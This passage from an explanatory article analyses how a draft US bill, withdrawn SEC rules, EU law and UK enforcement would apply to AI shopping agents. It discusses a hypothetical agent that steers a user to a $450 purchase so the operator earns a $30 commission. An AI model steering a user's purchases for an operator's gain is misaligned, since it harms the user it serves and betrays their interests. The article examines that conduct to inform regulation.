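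An agent could not manage a user's purchases in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records of its actions. It could not use the user's data for advertising. No contract, terms of service or consent could waive these duties.

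The $450 purchase would probably breach these duties, but the drafting is awkward. The text defines the agent as software, and software does not benefit from a $30 commission. A court would have to read "agent" to include the provider, or rely on the clauses about harm and expectations. The text also places the duties on the agent, while the provider must take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance. The FTC could hold the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so one steered purchase might not be enough, though a steering rule in the software would produce a pattern.

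The draft is also looser than the law for human agents in some respects and stricter in others. If the agent bought the $425 laptop and the operator took $30 from that seller, the draft might allow the payment because the user would suffer no obvious detriment. A human agent could not keep such a payment without consent. The draft is stricter about waivers, since a user could not waive its duties, while a human agent's client can agree to a conflict after full disclosure. Its ban on using data for advertising might even cover an ad chosen from the words of the current request, which would be a serious problem for free assistants.

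The draft requires records of "actions taken", which need not include the offers the agent rejected, the records an auditor would want most. The draft also lets independent bodies certify agents, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply unless someone shows otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its income from any one provider, but it could get all of it from providers as a group, which is a familiar weakness of paid auditing.

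Fines are the draft bill's strongest provision for small harms, because the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. Users could also complain to the FTC. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that the bill does not require providers to adopt the technical standards for delegation that it commissions. The registration requirement also covers people who run an agent only for themselves, which seems excessive because only their own interests are at stake.

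### Financial, EU and UK rules

In July 2023, the SEC proposed that brokers and advisers identify conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, and then eliminate them or neutralise their effect. Disclosing the conflicts would not have been enough. Critics objected that the proposal defined this technology broadly enough to include a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving its existing conduct rules, including Regulation Best Interest, in place. A broker that uses an AI agent therefore still has duties to its customers, but no special rule requires it to remove conflicts of interest from the software.

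EU law covers parts of the problem. Consumer rules require a service that shows search results to disclose clearly when a seller has paid for a higher ranking. This fits an agent that presents a list, but it is less clear whether an agent that returns only a completed purchase has shown search results. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. It would not cover a smaller operator, or any operator that favours an outside seller for a commission.

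The EU's AI Act is a poor fit. It bases most of its duties on a system's intended use, and Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that steering users towards products that pay a commission falls outside its categories. Its ban on manipulative techniques requires significant harm, and a $25 overcharge would probably not qualify.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 may matter more for its enforcement powers than for any new duty. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. With that power, it could treat thousands of $25 overcharges as one case. It would still need the operator's records or a well-designed test to show that the operator misled its customers or treated them unfairly.
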